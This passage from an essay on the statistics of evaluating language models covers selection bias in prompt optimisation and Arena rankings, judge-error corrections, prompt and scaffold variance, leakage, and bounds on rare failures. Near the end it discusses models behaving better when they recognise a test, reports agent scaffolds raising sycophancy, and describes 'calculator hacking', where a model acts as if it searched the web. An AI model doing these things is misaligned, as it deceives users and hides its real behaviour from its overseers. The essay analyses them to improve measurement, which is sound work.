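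| A Bayesian acceptance rule beats keeping any apparent gain | Not supported; it ended 2.1 points lower (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1) |
| Confirming the winner on separate items beats keeping any apparent gain | Not supported; it ended 1.6 points lower (p = 0.19) |

The Bayesian rule accepted a change only if its estimated true gain was positive after shrinkage, with the pilot results as a prior. The confirmation rule chose a candidate on half of the selection set and required it to win on the other half too. Hu and Tang also ran loops that required a significant result in McNemar's test. In eight runs on TREC with the 7-billion-parameter model and 16 items, these loops accepted only one change, compared with 19 under the simple rule, and the average real gain was 1.8 points instead of 14.0.

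Stricter rules helped when Hu and Tang replayed single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule gained 0.77 points more per decision than the simple rule. This advantage disappeared over whole runs on reused items. With so few items, a strict rule rejects many good early changes, and the incumbent's lucky score may already block some bad ones.

The overstatement also appears in established software. GEPA improves an instruction by having a model reflect on its failures, and MIPROv2 searches among a set of proposed instructions. Both return the candidate that scores best on a validation set, which serves as the selection set. Hu and Tang ran both tools with newer Qwen models and compared the reported gains with gains on held-out items. The table gives both sets of gains in points, and GEPA's results are those after 2,250 scoring calls.

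| Optimiser and task | 16 items: reported | 16 items: held-out | 256 items: reported | 256 items: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These figures don't undermine GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets, but they are a reason not to quote the validation score. A larger validation set made GEPA's reported scores more accurate but didn't clearly improve its instructions, because the small set let it try about ten times as many candidates on the same budget. On TREC, MIPROv2 did benefit from the larger set, but it needed 16 times as much evaluation.

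Shrinkage only partly corrected the gains that the loops reported. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops overstated their gains by 10.8 points on average. Shrinking every accepted gain reduced the average error to 0.7 points, but the typical (root-mean-square) error in a single run only fell from 15.5 points to 10.7. Scoring just the first and last instructions on 64 items the loop had not used removed the bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points, with a tenth as much evaluation as the loop itself required. This error is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so detecting an improvement of a few points takes a few hundred items.

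### Testing an update to the chosen model

A developer may train the chosen variant further and then ask whether the update helped. The cautious approach is to discard the selection set and compare the models before and after the update on fresh items. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, argue that reusing the selection set for this comparison is safe under certain conditions.

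The estimated gain from the update is the new model's score minus the old model's. Because the developer chose the old model for its high score on these items, that score is probably too high and the estimated gain too small. Reusing the items also halves the number of new answers needed, because the old model's answers already exist. A developer who can generate 256 new answers can compare the models on 256 reused items or 128 fresh ones.

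A bias that is in the safe direction on average doesn't guarantee a low rate of false approvals, so Chen and Li use a one-sided exact McNemar test. It counts only splits between fixed and broken items that are at least as favourable to the update as the observed one. The developer accepts the update if the p-value is at most 0.05. An update that fixes 20 items and breaks 10 just passes, with p = 0.049. The test can pool reused items with fresh ones.

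The proof considers the items that only one of the two models gets right. If the update is no better than the old model, then before selection each of these items is at most as likely to be a repair as a breakage. When an item is a repair rather than a breakage, the old model got it wrong, which lowers that model's selection score and makes it less likely to have been chosen. Selection therefore puts the update at a disadvantage, and the chance of accepting a useless update stays at or below 5%. This holds however strongly the candidates' answers to the same item are correlated.

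The guarantee holds only if the items are independent draws from one population, which excludes clustered questions, and are all scored 0 or 1 under the same rule. The developer must choose the candidate with the highest score, with a fixed rule for ties, and must settle the method, data and random seed for each possible update without reference to the selection set. The 5% limit applies to a single update and doesn't cover Hu and Tang's loops, which choose the best of four updates on the same items and then repeat the process.

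Chen and Li tested the method on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. In each of 112 repetitions, they chose the best of three fine-tuned models on 256 items and then trained it further. Half of the updates used balanced data meant to help, and the rest used data meant to cause forgetting or overfitting. The tasks were inflection, which means producing the correct form of a word (40 repetitions on Qwen and 24 on Mistral), and Banking77 (48 on Qwen). The fresh test in the table had the same budget of new answers.

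| | Inflection | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful training accepted, reuse | 26 of 32 | 22 of 24 |
| Helpful training accepted, fresh test | 28 of 32 | 21 of 24 |
| Harmful training accepted, reuse | 1 of 32 | 0 of 24 |
| Harmful training accepted, fresh test | 0 of 32 | 0 of 24 |
| Final accuracy, reuse minus fresh test (95% interval) | −0.22 points (−0.72 to 0.27) | 0.23 points (−0.90 to 1.36) |

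The reuse test accepted only one "harmful" update, which raised test accuracy by 1.9 points. The old models' selection scores were too high by an average of 1.5 points for Qwen and 3.3 for Mistral on inflection, and by 1.7 points on Banking77. The method raised accuracy by 4.5 points on inflection and 5.4 on Banking77 compared with never updating. It gained 1.9 points on inflection and 16.8 on Banking77 compared with accepting every update, though the 1.9-point gain was not significant in a two-sided test after correction.

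Reuse did not beat the fresh test on accuracy at equal budget, and the two made identical decisions on the 24 Mistral repetitions. The helpful updates raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points on average, so half as many pairs were usually enough to detect them. In 112 earlier repetitions with inflection, reuse accepted 99 updates and the fresh test 86, which gave reuse an accuracy advantage of 1.0 points. But every update in those repetitions improved test accuracy, so any rule that accepted more of them would have done better. Reuse did save money by needing fewer new answers. The test can stop once no possible result on the remaining items would change the decision, and on Banking77 this saved an average of 96 of the 256 new answers, compared with 48 for the fresh test.

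### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Selection is hardest to correct for when readers can't see it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined private testing on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Several of them work at Cohere, which submits models to the site. Private testing meant a developer could test many variants, see their ratings and release the best one. The researchers tracked anonymous models on the site from January to March 2025 and attributed 10 to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They found none from academic laboratories.

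In an experiment to measure the benefit of choosing the best variant, two submitted copies of the same Cohere model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping intervals, so the gap between them was within the expected noise. That is correct, but this kind of noise produces the winner's curse. If the intervals, which extend about 21 points each way, are 95% intervals, publishing only the higher score of two identical copies would inflate the result by about 6 points on average.

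The two sides also disagree about how large the effect is with many variants. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. Arena objected that such figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ, and estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports Arena. With 3,000 votes against similar opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would appear about 14 points better than it is.

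Arena also argued that the bias fades as new users vote on the released model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. New votes do remove the bias from the rating, but a developer that tested 27 variants still has an advantage over a competitor that tested one, because it had more chances to find a variant that voters like. Arena's first public response had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that this didn't address the paper's point, since a developer can use the private scores to decide which model to release.

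Arena has since changed some of its rules. It first planned to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated 30 April 2026, any model tested anonymously before its release has a "preliminary" score until it collects enough fresh votes, though the policy doesn't specify how many. A developer that wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Under both versions, any developer can test multiple variants, and Arena shares the results with the developer privately. Neither version sets a public limit on variants, such as three at a time, or requires permanent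 publication of every score, both of which Singh and colleagues had requested. Arena's paid evaluation service has meanwhile reached annualised revenue of $100 million, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

When a developer doesn't report how many variants it tried, a reader can still ask how many it could have tried before the chosen model's lead stopped being statistically significant. Yang and Chen calculate this number for different assumed correlations between the variants. In the scenarios they consider, 27 correlated variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones at a 5% significance level. In their analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 leads over the next model down were too small to be significant even if the developer had tried only one variant. Unreported selection therefore matters mainly for the few leads that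 pass an ordinary significance test. For example, the third-placed model's lead is no longer significant if the model was the best of three or more variants.

### One checkpoint or a training recipe

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights, and a *training recipe* is the data, settings and procedure that produced it. Testing one checkpoint on held-out questions is enough to decide whether to release it, but a claim about the recipe requires several training runs, no matter how many test questions are used.

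Results can vary widely between runs. With 16 selection items, Hu and Tang's simple loop gained an average of 13.7 points on TREC for the smaller model over eight runs, and the standard error implies a standard deviation of about 8 points between runs. With 256 items, the standard deviation was about 2 points. These runs differed in their selection items as well as their random choices, but both would also vary for someone repeating the recipe.

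Suppose a developer trains five models with each of two recipes and tests them all on the same large held-out set. The first recipe's models score 72.1, 70.4, 73.0, 69.8 and 71.7, and the second's score 70.9, 69.2, 71.8, 70.1 and 68.5. The averages are 71.4 and 70.1, a difference of 1.3 points. The variances between runs are 1.68 and 1.73, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.68/5 + 1.73/5), or 0.82 points. With so few runs, the multiplier comes from the t-distribution and is 2.31, which gives a 95% interval of −0.6 to 3.2 points for the difference. The best checkpoint may well be worth releasing, but the evidence that its recipe is better is weak. The interval covers only variation between runs on these questions, so a claim about new questions must also account for the uncertainty from sampling questions.

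Comparing the best of ten runs of one recipe with a single run of another is unfair, even on a held-out set. If true accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the best of ten runs is truly about 2 points better than the average run, and the lead will also appear on a held-out test even if the recipes are identical. The comparison should use the average of all runs. If the recipe includes training ten models and keeping the best, the developer should repeat the whole process several times for each recipe.

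### A procedure for selecting a variant

1. Before scoring anything, divide the items at random into a selection set and a held-out set, keeping clusters whole and removing duplicates. Hu and Tang later found 12 TREC questions with identical text in both their held-out set and the remaining items, though removing them didn't change the conclusions. Decide which score will determine the winner and how large a gain would justify replacing the current model.

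2. Make the held-out set large enough to detect that gain. If the new and current models disagree on 10% of items, 1,000 held-out items give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.8 points.

3. Score every variant on the selection set and choose the best. All tuning of prompts, settings and stopping points belongs in this step. Treat the winner's score as a means of choosing, and use shrinkage if a rough estimate is needed before the final test.

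4. Run the winner and the current model once on the held-out set, and calculate the paired difference and its interval. Testing only the winner here avoids a correction for the number of variants. If the result is disappointing and the developer goes back to try more variants, these items have become part of the selection process, and the next winner needs a new held-out set.

5. Report the held-out result with the number of items, the selection score, and the number of variants tried, including abandoned ones. State how the variants differed and how many training runs each recipe had.

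## Errors that a larger sample does not remove

The winner's curse shrinks as the selection set grows. Other errors stay the same size no matter how many items the evaluator runs, because they come from the scoring, wording or choice of items. A *bias* is the part of an estimate's error that would recur every time the sampling was repeated. The typical (root-mean-square) error of an average is √(SE² + bias²), and an ordinary confidence interval accounts only for the SE.

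Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful, but a second language model, used as a judge, flags 4.7% of all the answers. With 10,000 answers, the 95% interval is 4.3% to 5.2%. With a million, it is 4.70% to 4.78%. The extra answers make the estimate more precise, but it is still 2.7 points too high.

### How a judge's errors change a rate

Two probabilities describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags a harmful answer, and its *specificity* is the probability that it passes a harmless one. If a share θ of the answers is harmful, the judge flags a share

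p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

When only 2% of answers are harmful, even a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags more harmless answers than harmful ones, because there are 49 harmless answers for every harmful one.

| True rate | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 3.9% |

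The second model gives half as many harmful answers as the first, yet its flagged rate is only 18% lower. The gap in percentage points shrinks less, from 1.0 to 0.87, because the formula multiplies every difference in θ by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as *Youden's J*. The false alarms also add noise. With separate sets of prompts, detecting the difference between these models with 80% power takes about 8,500 answers from each, compared with 2,300 if the judge makes no mistakes.

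Solving the formula for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first model, this is (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87, or 2%. The result depends heavily on the specificity. An estimated specificity of 96% would give 0.9%, and an estimate of 98% would give 3.1%.

The evaluator has to estimate both error rates from answers that people have labelled, so the interval must include the uncertainty of those estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the standard error as

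SE = (1/J) × √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ )

where q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ is the specificity, n is the number of answers that only the judge scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers that people labelled. With 10,000 judged answers and 600 labelled ones, about 12 of them harmful, the standard error is 0.85 points. Judging an unlimited number of answers would lower it only to 0.82, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity on 588 harmless answers.

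Lee and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. The uncorrected score was too high when the true accuracy was below 75% and too low when it was above. Its confidence intervals almost never contained the true accuracy unless that accuracy was close to 75%. With 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

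### When the judge errs differently on different models

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, its mistakes shrink the gap between them but can't reverse it, whereas different error rates can. Suppose the specificity is 97% on the first model's answers and 96% on the second's. The first model's true rate of 2% then appears as 4.7%, and the second's true rate of 1% appears as 4.9%. Correcting both with a specificity of 97% gives 2.0% for the first model and 2.1% for the second, so the order is still wrong.

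*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger reversal in real data. Two judge models graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with intervals that excluded zero. The judges' J was only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Because the correction divides by J, error rates that don't match the model being graded distort the result most when J is small.

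These judges were barely better than chance on Gemma's biology answers, and a stronger judge would leave less room for such errors. But the shared correction also failed on mathematics, where J was moderate for both models and did not differ significantly between them. Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead, yet the shared correction put it significantly behind with both judges, by 8.9 and 5.7 points. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and treating a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction.

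A judge may also prefer answers written by the same model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) disputes how much of this kind of preference depends on authorship, because a model that fails a question may also judge answers to it badly, whoever wrote them. When the paper used a baseline that allows for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. Either cause can bias a comparison between models.

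### Correcting the average with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the judge's average on a large set of answers and subtract its average error on a small labelled set:

estimate = mean(judge's score, N unlabelled answers) − mean(judge's score − human score, m labelled answers)

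Suppose people label 600 randomly chosen answers and find 12 harmful, while the judge flags 28 of the same 600. The judge's rate is then 2.7 points too high on the labelled set. Subtracting this from 4.7% on another 10,000 answers gives about 2.1%. The two sets are independent, so their variances add up:

SE = √( Var(judge − human)/m + Var(judge)/N )

The first term is usually larger, and only more labels or a better judge can reduce it. No assumption about the judge's accuracy is needed, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the same population.

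A later version multiplies the judge's scores by a factor λ, chosen to minimise the variance:

estimate = mean(human score, labelled) + λ × ( mean(judge's score, unlabelled) − mean(judge's score, labelled) )

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. The best λ is Cov(human, judge)/Var(judge) × N/(N + m), which is 0.36 here. The table compares the methods for a true rate of 2%, with the same 600 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled answers.

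| Method | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 0.21 points | 2.7 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 0.85 points | about 0 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.75 points | 0 |
| Human labels alone | 0.57 points | 0 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.36 | 0.47 points | about 0 |

Two of the corrections can be less precise than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues find that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for their correction to be more precise than human labels alone, even at a true rate of 50%, where a judge helps most. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the original prediction-powered estimate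 has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction, and that for 0/1 scores the tuned version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

The share of human labels that a judge saves is roughly the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones. In the example that is 0.33, so the 600 labels with the judge give about the same precision as 870 labels without it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of labels needed. The savings they measured in practice were smaller still. This seriously limits developers of the newest models, who may have no better model to use as the judge.

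When two systems are compared, the human scores and the judge's scores both become paired differences. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tried this on six translation datasets, with 20 to 200 human-scored texts and 800 scored only by machine. Intervals from one language model judge alone were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. With few labelled texts, the usual significance test could produce too many false findings. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) likewise found its formulas unreliable below 20 labels.

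How the evaluator chooses which answers to label matters more than the choice of formula. Suppose an evaluator saves effort by labelling a set in which half the answers are harmful. The judge flags 46.5% of that set, which is 3.5 points too few, so the original prediction-powered method adds 3.5 points to the 4.7% and reports 8.2%. The sensitivity and specificity correction still gives 2%, because those two rates don't depend on the share of harmful answers. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but it can go wrong when the rates themselves change, as Fiedler's results show. The safest design is to label a fresh random sample of each model's own answers and use the tuned method. When questions are clustered, the evaluator should draw and analyse whole clusters.

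*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) offers a stopgap for a new model whose outputs nobody has labelled yet. It treats the judge's errors on earlier models as a sample of the error to expect on the new one. This widens the interval by a realistic amount if the new model resembles the earlier ones, but could mislead if the new model has a style that the judge has not scored before.

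All these methods estimate the average that the human labellers would have given. If the labellers overlook a kind of harm, the corrected rate will not include it either.

### Prompt wording, scaffolds and parsers

An evaluator who writes one prompt template has taken a sample of size one from the wordings that would have served equally well. The same applies to the scaffold around an agent and to the *parser*, the code that finds the final answer in a model's text. If scores vary between wordings with variance σ_w², an average over n items and V wordings has variance

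Var(s̄) = σ_item²/n + σ_w²/V

where σ_item² is the variance of a single score with the wording fixed. With one wording, the second term stays at σ_w² whatever n is. Suppose equally good wordings move model A's score with a standard deviation of 2 points. Its standard error on 500 questions is then 2.8 points instead of 1.9, and 10,000 questions would lower it only to 2.0. Dividing the original 500 questions at random among five wordings gives 2.1 points, with no extra answers.

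In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models score 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, each under five wordings. With 100 pairs, intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage of the average over all 15 combinations. With 2,000 pairs, coverage fell to 78%, because the intervals had narrowed around the result for one combination.

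Which choice matters most depends on the test. On a safety benchmark with 141 items, differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance of the average, while the main effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings halved the standard error at nine times the cost. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Messing therefore recommends running a small pilot that varies all of these choices before spending the main budget. Averaging over judges removes only the errors on which they disagree, so human labels are still needed to address errors they share.

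A fifth MMLU wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses reached the length limit before giving an answer. Messing excluded this wording. Including it and scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to the prompts from 3% to 70%. The average alone doesn't distinguish such format failures from a lack of knowledge. An evaluator can catch them by counting responses with no readable answer and reading a sample of the responses that scored 0.

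*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured larger effects by altering the questions themselves. It added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and irrelevant context, and used a language model to write paraphrases. In a check, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the necessary information. The table shows the average drop in points over six multiple-choice benchmarks, using the most harmful change of each type.

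| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding with symbols or spaces | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical change lowers scores less. Newer models have since replaced the two commercial ones. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's average drop under word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

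Comparisons would be safe if every model lost the same amount, but a single type of change altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. Some of these reversals are between models with close scores, and Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so random variation in the answers also contributes. For the same reason, they describe their estimate of the variance due to prompts as an upper bound. That estimate is about half the total variance for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

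Scaffolds also affect models unequally. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks by 17 models under six scaffolds. Even after adjustment for each model's general ability and each scaffold's general quality, scores varied across combinations of model and scaffold with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Using the gap between two models under one scaffold to estimate their gap under another therefore introduces an additional standard error of about 4.9 points. The benchmark's published intervals, which account only for variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. No pair remains separate when the intervals also account for variation due to scaffolds.

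Behaviour rates can change even more. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), running six models as agents changed their pooled rate of sycophancy by 12.8 points, in the same direction for five of the six. A developer who tests a model as a chatbot and then releases it as an agent has not measured the agent's rate.

If the claim concerns one product with a fixed system prompt and scaffold, the interval should not include any of this variance, and the evaluator should test exactly that configuration. Users will still word their prompts in their own ways and make typos.

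### Leaked and mislabelled items

A *leaked item* is one that the model met during training, with or without its answer. If a share c of the items has leaked, and the model's accuracy is a on clean items and a_L on leaked ones, its expected score is

a + c × (a_L − a)

If 10% of the test items have leaked into a model's training data, and the model answers 95% of those and 70% of the rest correctly, it scores 72.5%. The extra 2.5 points would look like a real lead over a model that had not seen the items.

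A developer can search the training data for long passages that match the test, but may miss translated or reworded copies. Outsiders can compare scores on old items with scores on items written after the model's training ended. This comparison needs many items, because with 500 of each and 70% accuracy, the smallest detectable difference is about 8 points, more than three times the effect in the example. The new items may also be harder. For example, the small reasoning model's lower score on the second AIME contest could reflect leakage, difficulty or chance. Testing a model that finished training before either set existed helps, because its drop in score measures the difference in difficulty.

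Rewording the old items makes a paired comparison possible, but a drop in score after rewording is not proof of memorisation. Brittlebench reports that models also lose points when someone adds typos or quotation marks to a question.

Training on similar material can inflate a score even when no test item leaks. Messing cites Singh and colleagues, who found that access to Arena data raised performance on Arena-style prompts by up to 112%, without corresponding gains on outside benchmarks. A search for copied items would miss this problem, and only a test from a different source can show that the improvement is narrow.

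A *mislabelled item* has a wrong answer in the key. If this is true of a share e of the items, a model that answers everything correctly scores 1 − e. On a four-option test where wrong answers fall evenly among the other options, a model with true accuracy a scores

(1 − e) × a + (e/3) × (1 − a)

With 5% of items mislabelled, models with true accuracies of 96% and 92% score 91.3% and 87.5%. The gap hardly changes, but the better model's apparent error rate more than doubles, from 4% to 8.7%. Mislabelled items therefore matter most near the top of the scale, where most of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the key. A score above 1 − e, here 95%, is suspicious. A model that scores 98% on this test must have reproduced the key's mistakes on at least 3% of the items, which suggests that it was exposed to the key.

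Errors can be far more common than 5%. They affected nearly half of the airline tasks in τ-bench, and Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out. An evaluator can find possible errors by looking for items that strong models fail and weak ones pass, or items where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Checking only the items that models fail creates a new bias, because it restores the points they wrongly lost but keeps the points they gained by matching a wrong key. If experts also check a random sample of items, that sample gives an unbiased estimate of e.

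### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. If it shows a behaviour at rate b when it suspects nothing and at rate b_T when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share r of the test prompts, the measured rate is

(1 − r) × b + r × b_T

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to 2% of prompts in real use, but recognises 60% of the test prompts as tests and never answers those harmfully. The measured rate is then 0.8%, and adding more prompts of the same kind only narrows the interval around 0.8%. Labelling a sample of the answers can correct judge error but not this error, because the labels would accurately describe behaviour that differs from the model's behaviour in real use.

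When a model writes out its reasoning, an evaluator can count how often the reasoning mentions a test and compare the behaviour rate with and without such mentions. The count misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. The comparison can also mislead, because the prompts that look most artificial may differ in other ways, such as how openly they ask for something harmful.

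A better experiment uses two versions of each scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one with realistic names, files and small irregularities. The paired difference between the versions estimates the effect of those signs. Finding no difference is only weak reassurance, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests, or neither. Prompts from real conversations avoid many artificial features, but missing files or tools that don't work may still reveal that the environment is a test. The most direct check compares behaviour in the test with behaviour after release, but its results come too late to inform the release decision.

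### Test prompts unlike real use

A test can also mislead because its prompts differ from those that users send. Survey researchers call it *coverage error* when a sample leaves out part of the population. Messing's example is a toxicity benchmark that contains no coded hate speech. It gives precise estimates for the kinds of speech it includes but none for coded hate speech.

When the test and real use contain the same kinds of prompt in different proportions, the evaluator can *reweight* the results by each kind's share of real traffic, as with the knowledge and coding questions for models A and B. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10% of the 400 deliberately difficult prompts in a test and 1% of the 100 ordinary ones. Its unweighted refusal rate is 8.2%. If only 2% of real requests are difficult, the reweighted rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.2%.

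The standard error of the reweighted rate is 1.0 point, nearly as large as the rate, because almost all the weight is on 100 ordinary prompts, only one of which the model refused. The 500 prompts give about as much precision as 104 equally weighted ones. An evaluator who plans to reweight should therefore collect prompts in roughly the proportions of real traffic, and oversample difficult ones only for a separate estimate. Measuring behavior too rare to appear in such a sample requires other methods.

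Reweighting also assumes that a model's average score on test prompts of each kind matches its average on real prompts of that kind. It can't correct for the difference between a carefully written medical question in the test and a hurried one with typos in the tenth turn of a real conversation. Finer categories make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer test prompts in each category.

Reweighting can't correct for kinds of prompt that are missing from the test, because the test provides no average for them. If they make up 5% of traffic, the refusal rate in the example could be anywhere from 1.1% to 6.1%, even before sampling error. The weights also have errors. A company usually estimates them by having a model classify its logs, so the formula for sensitivity and specificity applies again. A classifier that wrongly labels 3% of ordinary requests as difficult would more than double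 the apparent share of difficult ones.

Where privacy rules permit, sampling prompts from the logs is better than reweighting a test. Prediction-powered inference suits this well. A judge scores a large random sample, and people label a small part of it. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the labelled prompts come from a different mix than the large sample. But people ask different things of a more capable model, so even a perfect sample of last month's requests may not represent what they will ask the new one.

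## Rare and severe behaviour

Even a perfect random sample of user requests may contain no example of a rare behaviour. The sample average and its usual standard error are then both 0%. But a developer who runs 1,000 independent tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%. With a million uses a day, that rate would mean 3,000 daily failures.

### What zero failures can rule out

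If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small clinical trials, solves (1 − p)ⁿ = α, where α is the accepted chance of error:

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

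With α = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.299%. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives −np ≈ log 0.05 ≈ −3, so the bound is about 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. With 20 tests, it gives a bound of 15%, compared with the exact 13.9%. The bound is one-sided, and the upper limit of a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is higher, at about 3.7/n.

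Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean tests needed for a chosen bound:

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Tests needed, with no failures | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 10 |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 1 |

An evaluator needs more tests to get the same bound if the model fails any of them. Matching the bound from 1,000 tests with no failures takes about 1,600 tests with one failure and about 2,100 with two.

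*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines how much a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known set of harmful requests called AdvBench, is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the rate is instead either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so the same test provides strong evidence about common failures and almost none about rare ones. In the first comparison, even a result with one failure would favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate predicts about five.

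These calculations assume that the tests are independent and that the judge detects every failure. With a design effect of 1.9, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 526 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.57%. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

Developers can get many more tests from their own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations and had an OpenAI model that was still in testing write the next reply. They set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the rule-of-three bound for 100,000 conversations.

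Williams and colleagues also forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 known kinds of misbehaviour. On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its browser tool while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live product, which a larger sample wouldn't correct. Sample size still limits the search for the rarest failures, because one that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing among a million.

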